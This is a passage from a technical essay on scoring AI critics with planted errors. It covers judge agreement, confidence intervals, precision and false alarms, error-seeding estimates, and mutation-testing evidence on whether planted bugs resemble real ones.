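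OpenAI's contractors rated on a seven-point scale whether a critique included the bug that a colleague had described. Most newer studies use a model as the judge, so researchers have to check the judge as well. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) had two doctoral students in security label 50 findings independently. The students agreed on all 50, and the model judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted in the study and found one mistake, so this judge probably made recall look slightly too low. The judges in *From Static to Dynamic* agreed less closely with people, with agreement scores between 0.67 and 0.73.

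A judge's mistakes also make critics look more alike. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the critiques that describe the bug and wrongly accepts 5% of those that don't. A critic with a true recall of 90% will score 86%, and one with a true recall of 10% will score 14%.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Some tests avoid the matching problem by having the critic judge only whether the work is correct or buggy. This rewards critics that reject almost everything, because a critic that always answers "buggy" has perfect recall. In *RTLReviewBench*, GPT-4.1 flagged 98.2% of the flawed modules but also 59% of the correct ones.

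*RTLReviewBench* audited all 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts to find out how many had sound reasons. The judges were GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They received the specification, both versions of the module and the failed simulation's output, but not the name of the model that had written the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled most of their disagreements.

The audit found that 1,234 explanations, or 94%, cited the real defect. Another 50 described a defect that didn't exist, 23 were too vague to identify one, and two remained in dispute. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that reset itself incorrectly, but neither mentioned the reset. Both instead blamed a construct that the hardware language allows.

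| Critic | Recall, counting any "buggy" verdict | Recall, requiring the real defect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |
| All twelve models | 95.7% | 90.2% |

The stricter count reverses the order of GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and removes almost half of Llama's catches. It is still fairly lenient, because the judges accepted explanations that only partly identified the defect.

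The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but they would have agreed on about 84% by chance because most explanations were sound. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. It was 0.54 here (roughly 9 points out of 16), which is only moderate. Each judge also favoured explanations from its own company's models, by up to 9 percentage points in Claude Sonnet's case. A person therefore checked all 50 explanations that the judges had labelled false and confirmed that 48 were false.

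## How do catches become a score?

Suppose a critic reviews ten documents with four planted errors in each, and a judge decides that its comments describe 28 of the 40 errors. The critic's recall is 28/40, or 70%.

### The margin of error

Another 40 errors from the same inserter would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a common way to express this uncertainty. If the critic catches a share p of n errors, the limits are:

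(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives a similar answer in this case but is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For a critic that caught all 40 errors, it gives 100% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the simpler method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

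Both formulas treat the 40 results as independent, meaning that catching one error doesn't change the chance of catching the next. Results from the same document often aren't independent. If a document relies on mathematics that the critic handles badly, the critic may miss all four of its errors, and those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a sliding scale, which here runs from ten independent observations, if the results within each document always agree, to 40, if they are unrelated.

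An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole documents. A program draws ten documents at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and keeps all four results from each. It calculates the recall, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the recall values. The critic caught 28 errors in every row below, but the interval depends on how those catches were spread across the documents.

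| Errors caught in each document | Interval from resampling documents |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 63% to 75% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 48% to 90% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 40% to 100% |

The top interval is narrower than the Wilson interval, but I would not trust it, because results across ten documents can easily be this similar by chance. When results do cluster by document, planting errors in more documents improves the estimate more than planting extra errors in the same ten.

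In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and resampled whole papers in this way. On the astrophysics half of the test, clustering was slight. The number of catches per paper varied only 1.04 times as much as it would have if the results had been independent, perhaps because each paper contained four different types of error.

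Repeated runs create a similar problem. Running the critic three times produces 120 results from the same 40 errors. Song ran three review sessions per item for each set-up and averaged them before comparing set-ups.

Two critics that read the same documents should be compared document by document. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built from several models, caught 70.6% of the errors (± 6.2 points), and GPT-5.5 with a long prompt caught 61.3% (± 6.6). The intervals overlap, but a difficult paper tends to lower both scores. When the researchers repeatedly drew a sample of papers and calculated the difference between the two systems on that sample, Skepthical scored lower in only about one draw in a thousand.

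### Why planting leaves precision open

Of the critic's 56 comments, 28 match a planted error and the other 28 do not. If the evaluator counts every unmatched comment as a false alarm, precision is 50%. But the documents also contain natural errors. Suppose experts check the unmatched comments and confirm that 14 of them each describe a different natural error. Precision is then 42/56, or 75%.

Even the 75% overstates the critic's precision in ordinary use, because the planted errors gave it more chances to be right. If it wrote the same 28 unmatched comments about the original documents, 14 would be correct, and its precision would be 50% again.

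Comments that match no planted error are often right. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested model judges on answers that either repeated or avoided a planted false claim. People reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the claim. They found no genuine false alarms: 22 answers contained some other error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on published AI papers and examined 316 problems that it reported in 60 of them. They confirmed 263 (83.2%). If someone had planted errors in those papers and counted every other comment as false, all 263 would have lowered the checker's score.

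Other unmatched comments can't usefully be scored as right or wrong. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) classified 100 comments that described papers' limitations but matched nothing on its reference list. Only 13 were factually incorrect, 27 described plausible limitations that nobody had recorded, 40 were too specific to match, and 20 repeated limitations that the reviewed paper had already stated.

A list of natural errors has the same weakness if it is incomplete. *PROBE* lists 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed, but estimates that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 over five to ten years. Measured against the list, a bug finder that reported every bug in that estimate and nothing else would have a precision of only 26% to 47%.

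The problem carries over to any score that includes precision. One popular choice, which Song uses, is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The critic in the example has an F1 of 58% if all its unmatched comments count as false, and 72% if the 14 confirmed ones count as correct.

A score that leaves out precision rewards indiscriminate objections. A critic that objected to every sentence in every conceivable way would describe all 40 planted errors and score 100%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the more successful systems generally wrote more comments. The weakest caught 30 errors with 125 comments, and the best caught 71 with 512. McAleese and colleagues saw the same trade-off with CriticGPT. More comments didn't always mean more catches, since another setting of Litvak's best model wrote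 704 comments and caught 66 errors. But Litvak did not check the comments, and so could not tell how much of the difference in recall was gained by giving up precision.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected users' votes on the comments of a public paper-reviewing tool. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

### Ways to penalize false alarms

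The most direct remedy is to have experts check the unmatched comments. If there are too many to check, a random sample will give an estimate. The evaluator can also run the critic on unaltered copies to see how it behaves when no errors have been planted. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their critic on an unaltered copy of every paper and had models classify the resulting comments as confirmed, false or ambiguous.

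Comments on an unaltered copy have no answer key, so a judge has to decide whether each one is valid. When model judges decided whether a review mentioned a planted error, the correlation between any two judges was at least 0.90. When they decided whether general comments on unaltered papers were valid, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.58. The false-alarm rates in that study are therefore less certain than the catch rates.

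For short items, the evaluator can use matched pairs of correct and flawed versions, as *RTLReviewBench* does. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer relies on a clause replaced by a later amendment. A model's score is the share of flawed answers in which it caught the planted fault, minus the share of matched correct answers in which it reported any fault. A critic that flags everything therefore scores zero, and one that catches 70% of the flawed answers and flags 20% of the correct ones scores 50 points.

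Counting false alarms on the correct version works only if that version really is correct, which is rarely true of a whole paper. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues used reported at least one mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published papers. The number of correct items also matters. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested three methods on 553 planted faults but only 19 valid controls, and none raised a false alarm. Zero out of 19 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

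Another option is to limit the number of comments that count. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) asked models to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error, then counted only the first three or the first ten. GPT-5 found 19.2% of the planted errors in its first three passages and 39.1% in its first ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro found more errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the first three passages (15.7% against 12.6%) but fewer in the first ten (19.8% against 21.5%). A single limit could therefore give a misleading ranking, so it is safer to report recall at several limits.

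A limit on comments makes indiscriminate flagging useless, but a critic can reach the limit by reporting errors that were already in the paper. Xi and colleagues recognized that a model might lose credit for reporting a genuine error instead of the planted one, and chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the risk. The risk is probably still considerable, because Bianchi's checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. A critic allowed three comments could use all of them on such mistakes. Asking for serious errors helps, because most of the mistakes the checker reported were minor.

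### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Planted errors can also provide an estimate of how many natural errors the critic missed, which is what Harlan Mills used them for in 1972. Let S be the number of planted errors and s the number that the critic finds. Let N be the unknown number of natural errors and n the number of those that it finds. If the critic finds the same share of both kinds, then:

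n / N = s / S, so N = n × S / s

In the example, the critic found 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and 14 natural ones. The estimated total number of natural errors is 14/0.70 = 20, which leaves six undiscovered.

Now suppose the critic catches natural errors only half as often as planted ones. Its recall on natural errors is then 35%, so the total is 14/0.35, or 40, and 26 are still undiscovered. The test results are the same in both cases, so they can't show which estimate is right.

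The formula assumes that, on average, the critic is as likely to catch a natural error as a planted one. A software-testing guide from the US National Bureau of Standards states the condition more broadly, requiring planted and natural errors to have the same statistical properties. *Estimating the Number of Faults* (Lloyd, Yip and Chan, 1999) notes that estimates can also work if the chances of catching the two kinds differ by a known, constant ratio. But measuring that ratio requires natural errors that someone has already found, and these may be easier to catch than the rest.

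The estimate is more sensitive to this assumption than to uncertainty about recall. Dividing 14 by the two ends of the Wilson interval gives totals of about 17 and 26, but halving the assumed detection rate for natural errors raises the estimate from 20 to 40.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method on 17 Pascal programs that different people had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long the programs ran before failing. Both planted and natural errors could be arbitrarily hard to find, which the experimenters took as evidence that the two kinds are equally detectable. This evidence is fairly weak, because both kinds can include very hard errors and still differ in average difficulty. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, and a planted error occasionally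 corrected a natural one.

Mills's formula can also be applied to a more recent example, the paper checker. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker caught 60.0% of them. In the separate set of 60 published papers, they confirmed 263 natural mistakes. The formula gives a total of 263/0.60, or about 438, of which the checker missed about 175. If the checker catches natural mistakes half as often as planted ones, the total is about 877. Bianchi and colleagues didn't make this calculation and said only that their counts were probably conservative. The 60 papers are also not typical, since the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake in each.

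Mills also derived a confidence level for the case where testers find every planted error and no natural ones. Suppose one natural error remains, and testers are equally likely to find the errors in any order. The probability that they find all S planted errors before the natural one is 1/(S + 1), so the confidence that the program has no natural errors is S/(S + 1). A confidence of 98% therefore requires 49 planted errors (Pfleeger 1998, *Software Quality*). If the natural error is harder to find than the planted ones, it will come last more often, and the real confidence will be lower.

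Pfleeger points out that testers can't easily make planted errors representative, because they don't know what the typical errors are until they have found them. She suggests using records from similar projects, or having two groups test the program independently. If one group finds 25 errors, the other finds 30, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25 × 30/15, or 50. This second method needs no planted errors, but if both groups find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

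### Scores by severity and type

Critics with the same overall recall of 70% can differ greatly in which errors they catch. If half of the 40 errors are severe and half are minor, a critic could reach 28 by catching all 20 minor errors and eight severe ones, or all 20 severe errors and eight minor ones. If a severe error counts three times as much as a minor one, these critics score 55% and 85%. The weights are a judgment about how much harm a missed error would do. Labeling severity also takes care, since a subtle error in meaning can be harder to find than a conspicuous typo.

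Each subgroup also has fewer planted errors, so its score is less certain. For eight catches out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 22% to 61%.

It makes sense to weight each error type by how often it occurs naturally. Inserters often plant equal numbers of each type, which gives a rare type as much influence on the score as a common one. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are in mathematics and 20 are in text, and the critic catches 10 of the mathematical errors and 18 of the textual ones, for a total of 28. A second critic catches 15 and 11, for a total of 26, so it ranks lower. But if three quarters of natural errors are mathematical, the first critic's expected recall is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90%, or 60%, and the second critic's is 70%.

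The same reversal appears when published catch rates are combined with estimated natural frequencies. The catch rates below come from the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used. The frequencies come from the mistakes that Bianchi's checker reported in AI papers. Mistakes in text and cross-references count as general issues, and those in tables and figures count as numerical errors.

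| Error type | Natural frequency | Skepthical | GPT-5.5, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 54.0% | 73.8% | 90.5% |
| General issues | 36.7% | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| Numerical errors | 9.3% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| Citations | Not a separate type | 46.7% | 28.9% |
| **Overall, as planted** | | **70.6%** | **68.9%** |
| **Overall, reweighted** | | **77.5%** | **82.4%** |

Skepthical's lead of 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant, becomes a deficit of 5.0 points. Leaving out citations hurts Skepthical, but GPT-5.5 would still lead by 3.6 points if every mistake in text were a citation error. Recall is only part of the comparison. On unaltered papers, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's comments were clearly false, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's.

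The natural frequencies are also uncertain, because they come from a different field and from a checker that finds some types of mistake more easily than others. Litvak suggests correcting for the checker's uneven detection by dividing the number of reported errors of each type by the recall for that type, which applies Mills's formula to each type separately. The checker caught 66.7% of planted mathematical mistakes and 55.9% of those in text. The correction lowers the share of mathematical mistakes from 54% to 50%, which still leaves GPT-5.5 ahead.

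The correction works only if errors of the same type are equally easy to detect, and it fails completely for errors that no critic finds. Seven of Litvak's 100 planted errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. If a critic never catches a type of error, its recall for that type is zero, and no multiplier can show how many such errors there are.

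## Did planted faults stand in for real ones in software testing?

Software testing researchers had to ask whether planted bugs resemble real ones long before anyone used planted bugs to score critics. A test suite that catches most mutants (versions of a program with planted bugs) is useful only if it also catches the bugs programmers make. Researchers have compared planted and real bugs directly since the 1990s.

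### Two assumptions and a measure

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a small edit is a fair imitation of a mistake. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, in *Mutations* (2014), call this obviously wrong for large programs as a whole. But mutation testing only needs each individual bug to be a small step away from correct code. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests that catch all simple faults will also catch more complex ones.

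A mutant is coupled to a real bug if tests that catch the mutant also catch the bug. Suppose a programmer mistakenly divides by `len(trips)` in the train function, but the tests all pass because they use only trains that ran. A mutation tool then removes the check for cancelled trains, and this mutant passes the tests too. If the programmer sees the surviving mutant and adds a test with a cancelled train, that test will also expose the real bug, even though the mutant and the bug are on different lines and look nothing alike.

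The Ochiai coefficient measures how far a mutant and a real bug overlap in the tests they fail:

Ochiai = tests failed by both / √(tests failed by the bug × tests failed by the mutant)

If the real bug makes four tests fail, the mutant makes nine fail, and three tests are in both groups, the score is 3/√(4 × 9), or 0.5. A score of 1 means both make exactly the same tests fail. A crude mutant that makes 100 tests fail, including all four that expose the bug, scores only 4/√(4 × 100), or 0.2. The score depends on the tests available, so two faults that differ only on untested inputs appear identical.

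### Tests that catch mutants and tests that catch bugs

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 known real bugs. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and ran them on the real bugs and on a tenth of the possible mutants. The median suite caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real bugs.

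This is a close match, but it comes from a single program. Equal averages also don't show that the suites that caught more mutants were the ones that caught more real bugs. When other researchers repeated the experiment on Space with a different mutation tool, they found only a weak correlation between the two, according to Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*

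Andrews and colleagues also tested seven small programs with bugs that people had planted by hand and tried to make realistic. On average, the test suites caught 22 percentage points fewer of these bugs than of the mutants in the same programs. The researchers concluded that people tend to plant bugs that are too hard to catch. But the creators of the collection had thrown out about 38% of their original bugs because too many tests caught them, and another 18% because they were too hard to catch. Gopinath and colleagues point out that a set selected by difficulty can't show how difficult hand-planted bugs generally are.

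Just and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs and about 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If the extra test also killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the bug as coupled to that mutant. By this measure, 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant.

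Some of this came from tests reaching new code, which makes it easy to kill additional mutants. Among the tests that reached no new code, 40% killed no additional mutants and 45% killed only one to three.

The researchers also generated 35,141 test suites automatically and asked whether suites that exposed a real bug killed more mutants than suites that missed it. They found a significant difference for 182 of 194 bugs when they compared only mutants in code that both suites ran. Depending on the program, the suite that exposed the bug had the higher mutation score roughly 66% to 81% of the time. Mutants are therefore useful for judging which test suite is better, but unreliable for any single comparison.

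Google has tested coupling on bugs from its own software. During code review, its mutation tool shows programmers the mutants that survived their tests, to suggest tests they might add. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's programmers had fixed. They generated almost 400,000 mutants of the lines affected by the fixes, then looked for mutants that survived the tests before the fix but not after it. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs, or about 70%. In these cases, the tool could have pointed to a missing test when the programmer introduced the bug.

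The more often the tool had reported mutants in a file, the more test code programmers changed alongside that file, and the fewer new mutants survived. Testing did not increase in this way for files where programmers saw only coverage reports, which show the lines that tests run. Projects chose whether to use the tool, so some of the difference may come from how the teams that joined differed from those that didn't, although the researchers ruled out several other explanations.

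The figures of 73% and 70% give only limited support for using planted errors to score a critic. A bug counted as coupled if even one mutant matched it, and the studies generated an average of about 640 and 270 mutants per bug. They also mutated only the classes or lines that the fix had changed, which required knowing roughly where the bug was. An evaluator who plants ten mutants in new code can't assume that any of them behaves like a bug a programmer would make there.

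### Bugs that no mutant matches

Both studies examined bugs with no coupled mutant and asked whether a better editing rule could have produced one.

| Why no mutant was coupled | Just and colleagues, 95 bugs | Petrović and colleagues, sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| An existing rule was too limited | 25 (26%) | 14 (28%) |
| The tool lacked a suitable rule | 7 (7%) | 13 (26%) |
| No obvious rule would work | 63 (66%) | 23 (46%) |

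Some of these bugs are small. In one, a programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. A tool could imitate this by swapping similar library functions, but trying every possible swap would produce far too many mutants. In another, the code checked whether `u * v` was zero to find out whether either number was zero. If both numbers are tiny but nonzero, the computer can round their product to zero, and the check gives the wrong answer.

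The largest group in the Java study, 37 of the 95, consisted of incorrect algorithms that programmers had to modify or rewrite. No small edit to the corrected version recreates such a mistake. Petrović and colleagues similarly argue that mutants can help show whether a programmer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether it was the right algorithm.

Gopinath and colleagues compared the text of mutants and real changes, using patches from more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. A typical change involved three or four tokens, while standard mutation rules mostly alter one. Replacing one operator with another, a common rule in mutation tools, accounted for less than 1% of the changes in small, single-place bug fixes in all four languages.

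These figures are approximate, because the classifier that identified bug fixes was right 79% of the time and a patch may change more code than the original mistake involved. But the comparison raises a serious objection to the coupling effect. Earlier experiments had supported the effect by combining simple mutants into complex ones. Gopinath and colleagues point out that even if tests for simple mutants catch 90% of these combinations, real bugs might fall mostly in the other 10%. They also accept that mutants needn't look like real bugs if tests that catch one also reliably catch the other. The coupling studies suggest that this is often true, but not for about three bugs in ten.

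### Mutants written by models

Language models can make larger and more varied edits than fixed rules can, which should help them match bugs that the rules miss. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* compared the two approaches on 851 real Java bugs. It measured how often tests that expose a real bug also catch mutants of the same program. The rate was 76.5% for model-based methods and 44.2% for rule-based ones. This standard is looser than the one Just and colleagues used, since even a mutant so crude that it fails every test would meet it.

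The same study includes a stricter measure, the share of individual mutants that were coupled to a real bug. The best method, a tool called LLMorpheus running on DeepSeek-V3, reached only 52%, even though the researchers made its mutants from programs with a known bug.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, produced mutants closer to real bugs by giving the model relevant examples. Their system, SMART, divides Java code into chunks and searches for similar code in a collection of 130,000 real bugs and fixes. It shows the closest matches to a model, which writes the mutant. The researchers also trained the model on 13,760 earlier mutants that were coupled to real bugs, all from projects not used in the test.

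SMART had a detection rate of 92.6% on 1,991 real bugs, compared with 57.9% for the best previous method tested. Its average Ochiai score was 0.38, up from 0.26, so its mutants still overlapped less with the real bugs, on average, than the mutant in the worked example above, which shared three tests out of nine. The detection rate can be high even though the Ochiai score is modest, because a bug counts as detected if only some mutants match it, while the Ochiai average includes all of them.

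### Mutants of neural networks

A bug in a program that trains a neural network may not cause any ordinary test to fail, but it makes the network worse by an amount that varies from run to run. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, therefore trained each version five times. For every test input, they recorded how often the faulty network got it wrong when a correctly trained one got it right.

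Researchers compared two kinds of mutant on 86 real faults. To make the first kind, they changed the data or the training code, for example by mislabeling some of the data, and then trained a new network. To make the second, they altered a network after training, for example by shuffling some of its weights. They measured coupling as the share of a mutant's failures that the real fault also produced. If one input exposes the mutant in four runs out of five and the real fault in two out of five, that input alone gives a coupling of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

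Mutants made before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, and the highest median overlap in both directions for 64. The researchers counted ties in favour of these mutants, but the differences were also statistically significant. These mutants probably did better because an engineer's mistake also usually affects the network through training. *BuggyMLE* likewise plants its bugs in the project's code instead of the finished network, so it uses the approach that did better in this comparison.

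But the overlap was low for both kinds. For the various rules that act before training, the median was only about 0.15 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. These mutants also took far more time, because each one required new training runs, which lasted days for some of the programs.

### Bugs injected for fuzzers

A fuzzer searches for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Comparing fuzzers also requires known bugs, so Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) built LAVA to inject them automatically. LAVA finds parts of the input that a program reads but barely uses, then adds code that makes the program access the wrong part of its memory when those bytes contain a specific value. Each injected bug therefore comes with a known way to trigger it.

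The best-known LAVA benchmark, LAVA-M, contains more than 2,000 bugs in four small Unix programs. The two tools in the original test found less than 2% of them. Three years later, Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues (2019) reported that their fuzzer, Redqueen, had found more bugs in each program than the benchmark listed. LAVA had injected the extra bugs too, but its developers had not managed to trigger them and had left them off the list.

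Redqueen detects comparisons between part of the input and another value, then copies that value into the input. This helps with real programs, which contain many such comparisons. But nearly every bug in LAVA-M was triggered only when such a comparison succeeded, so this one technique could find almost all the bugs in the benchmark.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021), including some of LAVA's developers, tested how realistic injected bugs were. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found many injected bugs but none of the 50 known real ones in the same collection. Newer injection methods had made injected bugs harder to find, but these bugs were still much easier to reach than the real ones, which tended to lie further from the paths fuzzers usually explored.

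### From running code to reading it

A test only compares results, so whether a bug looks natural doesn't affect whether the test catches it. *Syntactic Vs. Semantic similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* (Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues, 2021) gives a Java example, translated here into Python. The function removes an item from a list and returns the item's contents, or `None` if there was no item.

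```python
# Correct
result = items.remove(index)
return result.get() if result is not None else None

# Real bug
return items.remove(index).get()

# Mutant
result = items.remove(index)
return result.get() if True else None
```

The real bug and the mutant both leave out the check for a missing item, so they fail exactly the same tests and have an Ochiai score of 1. The mutant is therefore a perfect substitute for evaluating a test suite, but a critic can easily spot it because hardly anyone writes `if True` in finished code. To find the real bug, a critic has to recognize that `remove` may return nothing.

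Ojdanic and colleagues compared four bug-planting tools on a large collection of real Java bugs and found that how closely a planted bug, or mutant, looked like a real one did not predict whether it behaved like one. PiTest, which uses simple fixed rules, produced mutants that behaved like 47% of the real bugs. For two tools designed to imitate the form of real bugs, the figures were 43% and 7%, though the tool with the lower figure made only one mutant per method and so had fewer chances to match a real bug. Researchers evaluating tests can reasonably choose PiTest and ignore how its mutants look, but anyone scoring a critic has to consider both appearance and behaviour.

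Results about redundant mutants may not carry over to critics either. At Google, tests killed either all or none of the mutants on more than 90% of lines with several mutants, so one mutant per line was enough. A critic could easily spot `if True` on a line but miss a subtler change to the same condition.

Some mutants suit both purposes. In one example from Wang and colleagues, SMART found a real bug in which a programmer had confused rows with columns, and used it to write a mutant for a charting program. The mutant counts the data series by calling `getColumnCount()` instead of `getRowCount()`. The line looks normal, so a critic can identify the error only by using the fact that the program stores each series in a row.

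## Do critics find planted errors more easily than natural ones?

Critics usually find planted errors more easily, but in the best-controlled comparison the difference in recall is small. *RTLReviewBench* tested twelve models on two sets of buggy hardware modules for the same 42 designs. The natural bugs came from language models' failed attempts to write the modules, and the planted bugs were made by applying mutation rules to correct modules. Each model reviewed every module once, for a total of 504 reviews per set. The models missed 28 natural bugs and 9 planted ones.

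Natural bugs were therefore about three times as likely to be missed. The difference looks much smaller when expressed as recall, which was 94.4% for natural bugs and 98.2% for planted ones. A team about to manufacture a chip should care more about the threefold difference, because it pays for every bug that remains.

### Two kinds of bug in the same designs

The modules are written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each model received one module and its specification, but no simulator. It had to call the module correct or buggy, or abstain, and give a short reason. The two buggy versions of each design shared a specification and a correct version, so differences in topic can't explain the result.

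Some mutants swap the two outcomes of a choice. The circuit below should output `b` when `sel` is 1 and `a` when it is 0:

```verilog
assign out = sel ? b : a;    // correct
assign out = sel ? a : b;    // mutant
```

Some mutants would be correct code for a different specification, so a critic has to compare them with what the circuit is meant to do. Ten of the full set of 50 mutants were of this type, and the models missed 5.0% of them, close to the 5.6% for natural bugs. They missed only 0.8% of the other mutants. Ten mutants are too few for a firm conclusion, but part of the gap between planted and natural bugs may come from the choice of editing rules.

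The size of the gap is also less certain than the number of reviews suggests. *RTLReviewBench* reports that the pooled difference is highly significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats the 504 reviews as independent, even though twelve models reviewed the same 42 bugs and one confusing bug can produce several misses. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for 9 of the 28 misses on natural bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted bugs, leaving 19 and 5 for the other eleven models combined. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones, so the direction is fairly secure, but no single model's change in accuracy was significant after correction for the number of models tested.

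*RTLReviewBench* suggests that mutants are easier because the change is a single visible token, while a model's natural bug is in code that the model generated to look right. Memorization could also make mutants easier, because a mutant is an almost exact copy of a public reference module that the critic may have seen in training, whereas a failed attempt may differ from the reference throughout. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not match the two kinds of bug for how much of the module they changed.

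The gap between planted and natural errors on identical tasks can be far larger for repair, as Claude Sonnet's results on Choi and colleagues' benchmark showed. The gap may have been so much smaller in hardware review because a critic can notice that a module violates its specification without knowing how to write a correct module.

### False alarms on correct modules

The models in *RTLReviewBench* rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times across the 114 designs left after the benchmark's audit. Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false-rejection rates ranged from 1.8% to 58.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13.2% of the correct modules.

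On the 42 shared designs, the false-rejection rate was 22.0% in the comparison with natural bugs and 20.6% in the comparison with mutants. Both comparisons used the same correct modules, so the type of bug could not affect this rate. More realistic bugs would make measured recall more informative, but not the false-rejection rate.

Suppose a team reviews 100 modules, ten of them buggy, using a critic that rejects 22% of correct modules. With its recall on natural bugs, the critic catches 9.4 of the ten on average, and with its recall on planted bugs, it catches 9.8. Either way, it also rejects about 20 correct modules, so roughly two thirds of its warnings are false. The engineers would notice these false alarms far more than the small difference in recall.

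In many false rejections, the model misapplied a Verilog rule. In others, it invented a requirement, for example about how the circuit should reset, or objected to a construct that the language allows. Asking a model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because it gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of modules.

By default, the models gave their verdict before their reasoning. In one case, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained why it was buggy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first helped some models a great deal. It cut GPT-4.1's false-rejection rate from 58.8% to 19.3%, but raised its miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%. That seven-point loss of recall is larger than the gap between planted and natural bugs, so a comparison of the two is fair only if the critic gets the same instructions for both.

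### A much larger drop on real code changes

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, all five models scored far lower on real code changes than on planted bugs. The researchers used 13 fixed rules to plant bugs in short pieces of code, producing 100 samples. They also collected 50 bug-fix pull requests (proposed code changes) from well-known projects such as React and Flask. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real changes. The other four models' scores were 94% to 99% lower on the real changes.

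Length could explain much of this. The median planted sample had 5 lines and the median real change had 117. The study found that scores fell steeply for longer changes and that length was the dominant predictor. But no planted sample exceeded 40 lines, and 48 of the 50 real changes exceeded 50, so the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the bugs themselves.

The labels for the real changes are a more serious problem. The researchers did not have people identify the bugs. A program marked the lines that each fix had removed or changed and treated them as the locations of bugs. Suppose a programmer repairs the train function with this change:

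```diff
-    return total / len(trips) if count else None
+    return total / count if count else None
```

The program would record a bug at this line. But a critic that reads the change sees the bug being removed and correctly raises no objection, which the scoring would count as a miss. The researchers could have avoided this by reversing each change, so that it appeared to introduce the bug, or by showing only the old code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* mentions neither, so the models may well have been reviewing the repairs.

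The automatic labels also cover more than bugs, since a fix often includes unrelated tidying. Haiku's reported catches and misses add up to 336 labels across the 150 samples. If each planted sample has one label, the real changes average nearly five each. Haiku wrote about two comments per real change, so even if every comment had been right, it probably could not have matched half of those labels.

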